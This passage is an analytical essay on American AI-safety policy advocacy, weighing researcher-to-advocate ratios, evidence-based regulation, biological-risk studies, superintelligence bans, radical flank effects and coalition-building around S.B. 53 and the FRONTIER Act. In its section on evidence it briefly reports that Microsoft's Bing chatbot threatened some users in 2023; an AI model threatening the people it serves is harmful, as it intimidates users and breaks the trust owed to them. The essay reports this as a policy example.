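He counted about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in American AI governance, based on job titles on public websites. He thinks this ratio is backwards, because a paper can't change how a company behaves until someone turns it into a bill and someone else persuades legislators to pass it. With few advocates, most research goes unused. He also counted 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, but acknowledged that most would have jobs there even if nobody campaigned for AI safety.

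In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee wrote that the true ratio was closer to five to one and that advocacy received less than 3% of all AI safety funding. The second figure is a share of a broader total that includes money for technical research.

Neither figure shows where an extra dollar would do the most good. Green-Lowe's method counts a think tank analyst who briefs congressional staff every week as a researcher. Ten more advocates might add little if they all visit the same offices. Green-Lowe can point to activity, including 406 congressional meetings in under two years, but his former colleague writes that nobody really knows what impact the Center has had.

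In the same account, funders object that weak advocacy groups use up officials' limited time, and that advocacy can backfire by fixing a bad rule in law or making the subject partisan, whereas a useless paper only wastes money. The Center itself also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early after disagreements about direction. Several people who knew the funders told the author that these failings mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy, so the closure is weak evidence that funders undervalue advocates.

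One commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that advocacy had already backfired, because advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration and its adoption of some of them had turned Republicans against a fairly neutral subject. Green-Lowe answered that an executive order is never bipartisan, and that advocates should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. This rule would reduce the risk, but it would also let either party veto what advocates can support.

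Green-Lowe's complaint about scarce money describes 2025 better than 2026, when Public First raised tens of millions of dollars. But much of the new money went into elections, and he wanted people who would meet with congressional staff and explain a draft.

### Acting before anyone knows which rule works

The first premise for keeping several measures in play is hard to deny, because nobody has results to compare. No country has had a frontier AI licensing system or a mature market for independent verifiers. Green-Lowe replies that campaigners don't need to find the best rule, because almost any sensible one would be better than none.

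He supports this with a calculation. A strict federal system would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. At a conservative $1 million per life, a one in a thousand chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the one in a thousand chance, for which he gives no evidence. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $1 billion, about what the industry would pay in one year.

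The calculation also doesn't show which rule to choose, because someone who assigned the same one in a thousand to licensing, audits or liability would get the same trillion dollars each time. It therefore supports doing something, but doesn't settle whether to press for one measure or several.

Some early choices are much harder to undo than others. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, but its compute threshold survives in the laws that copied it. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws. A victory there would therefore last, but so would a mistake.

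Federal preemption makes such a mistake more harmful. If Congress adopts audits and bars states from trying anything else, nobody will learn whether another rule works better. A campaigner who is unsure about the best measure therefore has more reason to accept a federal law that leaves states free to experiment, or one that expires unless Congress renews it.

### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

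Uncertainty about the rules can also be a reason to wait. In 2024 seventeen AI researchers wrote in the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. A year later twenty researchers, including all seventeen and the three leads of the California report, developed the position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They argued that evidence should inform AI policy, that political pressures often prevent this, and that policy should also help produce more evidence.

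Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered the 2024 essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), before the second article appeared. They argue that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from appearing, largely because companies hold much of it. For example, in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

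The evidence is also uneven. Researchers can easily measure whether a model produces a slur, but subtler bias is harder to detect, and effects on society are harder still. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights made engineers less attentive to warnings before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

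Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by forbidding a release, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it, such as by requiring them to document a risk assessment. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules generate the missing information.

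They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

The two sides are close on this point. The 2024 essay called for strong evidence only for policies that would commit governments to a great deal, and it also supported incident reporting and more research into risk. Casper and colleagues want governments to act now on measures that commit them to little. S.B. 53, which passed later in 2025, consists mostly of such measures.

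They still disagree about motives. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the essay did not list. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had co-founded an AI company, and another was a vice president at Meta. The essay should have listed these ties, but they don't refute its argument, which twelve other people also endorsed.

The line between process and substance is also not always clear, because an audit becomes a substantive rule once a bad result can block a release. Two campaigners who both ask for "mandatory audits" could therefore need very different amounts of evidence.

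Casper and colleagues consider the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter laws. They reply that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. They don't address the opposite possibility, that a disclosure law could make lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem, which would close a policy window. People who think a catastrophe could come within a few years have the most reason to worry about this, because they may not get another chance.

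### Biological weapons and the cost of a failed warning

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), the policy researcher Anton Leicht gives an example of advisers losing trust when they are wrong. Leicht writes that advocates used the threat of AI-assisted pathogens to make AI risk vivid to officials, some of whom became more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current systems posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.

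Leicht grants that most organisations hedged their claims, but thinks the hedges were lost in short meetings and news reports. This is plausible, and he worked close enough to the subject to have seen it. But he names no official who stopped listening and gives no data on trust before and after.

Studies of the kind he describes did exist. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack produced no better plans with a language model than with the internet alone. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI warned, more worryingly, that their models might soon help novices.

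In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised laboratory trial that tested whether AI models help novices carry out tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

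The trial is evidence against any claim made in 2023 that chatbots already let an amateur make a pathogen. It doesn't refute those who said future models might and asked for tests to find out. It also can't rule out a moderate benefit from the mid-2025 models, and it provides little evidence about models released since.

The trial also doesn't measure what officials think of advocates. The best available sign is that, after the supposed loss of trust, California's legislators included expert-level help with a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks that S.B. 53 requires developers to plan for. This suggests the damage was neither general nor permanent, although advocates may have lost influence with individual offices.

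Advisers can also lose trust by taking sides, even if their forecasts prove right. Leicht observes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 politicians welcomed experts who could explain an unfamiliar technology. Later, an aide could find an expert's position on SB 1047 with one search, and the expert no longer looked neutral.

Staying silent is also risky. Green-Lowe argues that if experts had kept quiet about a danger until the politics improved, the public would later have asked why they hid it. Experts can limit both risks by saying what they expect, how sure they are and what result would change their minds. A warning that "models may reach this level within two years, and here is how to test for it" can turn out wrong without making its author look dishonest.

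### The demand to ban superintelligence

The case for pressing for a single measure is clearest when that measure is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work. Someone who thinks nobody could control such a system won't expect audits and incident reports to solve the problem, and so would see keeping several moderate measures in play as a waste of time.

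In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama.

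ControlAI, a British campaign group that also wants to prohibit superintelligence, lobbies members of Parliament individually. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its campaign. They backed a warning about superintelligence, but what they asked the government for was binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. A licensing law or compulsory testing could satisfy that request, so their support doesn't show that they wanted a ban.

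The Sanders-Casar proposal goes further than either, because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Its summary, which WLRN quotes, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The first part of that definition would be hard to apply. A company could point to some task at which its model still does worse than a person, and a regulator could point to many at which it does better. Whoever writes the test would decide how much of the industry the ban covers. So even this simple demand leaves several choices open, including the definition, whether the ban can ever end, and who would decide to end it.

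Green-Lowe took a position between the ban and ordinary regulation. The Center did not campaign for a pause, but it wanted government to monitor large data centers and advanced chips closely enough to be able to impose one. Supporters of a ban could object that a government waiting for clear danger may act too late.

### Radical demands and moderate bills

Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the influence of a movement's more extreme members on its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the extreme group makes the moderates look reasonable, and negative if it discredits them. Herbert Haines developed the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that moderate Black organisations received more outside money as radical groups became more prominent in the 1960s. His data can't fully separate the radicals' influence from that of growing public attention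 to civil rights.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) asked nearly 2,800 people in two online studies to read about animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda pursued by ordinary means did not.

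A study of real protests found a similar pattern. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so something else may have caused both changes.

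The campaign for a ban has a radical agenda but mostly uses petitions, meetings and bills, so it resembles the condition in which the experiments found no benefit to moderates. The experiments also measured public support for organisations, while a moderate AI bill needs votes from legislators who know the subject and bargain over details. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect a proposed ban to help the FRONTIER Act much.

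California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are a closer comparison. Leicht predicted in 2024 that the opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective next time because they now knew each other and had their arguments ready. SB 53 became law a year later, which counts against the strongest version of his prediction. But the bill lost its audit requirement before it passed, so its opponents still had influence, even if the bill gained from looking moderate beside SB 1047.

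A negative effect is possible at the federal level, because opponents can treat every safety proposal as an attempt to destroy the industry. When company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied that strong regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Their appeal was much milder than a ban. Opponents who describe moderate requests that way may not need a proposed ban to make their argument, though a bill containing one gives them an easy example.

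Congress passed neither kind of bill before the elections, so the outcome doesn't show which way the effect ran. Researchers could look for it in the new Congress by telling a randomly chosen half of the undecided members about the proposed ban, then asking all of them about the FRONTIER Act. Their answers would be weaker evidence than votes, but they would come from the people whose votes the bill needs.

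### Backing one measure for different reasons

Campaigners may be able to unite on a measure without settling their wider disagreements. This would be an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from constitutional theory for an agreement on what to do between people who differ about why. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements for AI policy when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They cite as an example the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with conflicting philosophies could all accept.

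S.B. 53 had some of these features. Economic Security California Action and Anthropic didn't have to agree about corporate power to support the same disclosure rules. As long as each group is open about its reasons, legislators can see what kind of alliance it is, and the groups aren't engaging in stealth issue advocacy.

Such an agreement also reduces the need for certainty. If people who fear extinction, people who worry about fraud and people who want fair competition all have reasons to support incident reports, the measure is still useful to some of them even if one group's forecast is wrong. By contrast, most of the value of a ban on superintelligence depends on a single prediction about what such systems would do.

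Leicht objects that alliances have drawbacks. European safety advocates wanted the AI Act to include rules for general-purpose models, but they ended up defending the entire law, which was much broader and had other parts that were unpopular with industry and the right. He also warned American advocates against joining campaigns over data centers or lost jobs, and against another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California. The success of SB 53 is evidence against his last warning, since Congress later borrowed some of that bill's definitions. His point about alliances still applies to any group that hopes to work with both parties.

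These agreements can also break down when the text changes. A clause that one member considers minor may be another's only reason for joining, as safety groups discovered when the FRONTIER Act combined federal duties with limits on state law. Members can prepare by deciding early which changes would make each of them withdraw.

The signatories of the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders agreed on a claim about existential risk but left the practical details open. To make the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe, which is meant to avoid such theoretical claims, they would have to settle those details and could leave out the claim about extinction.
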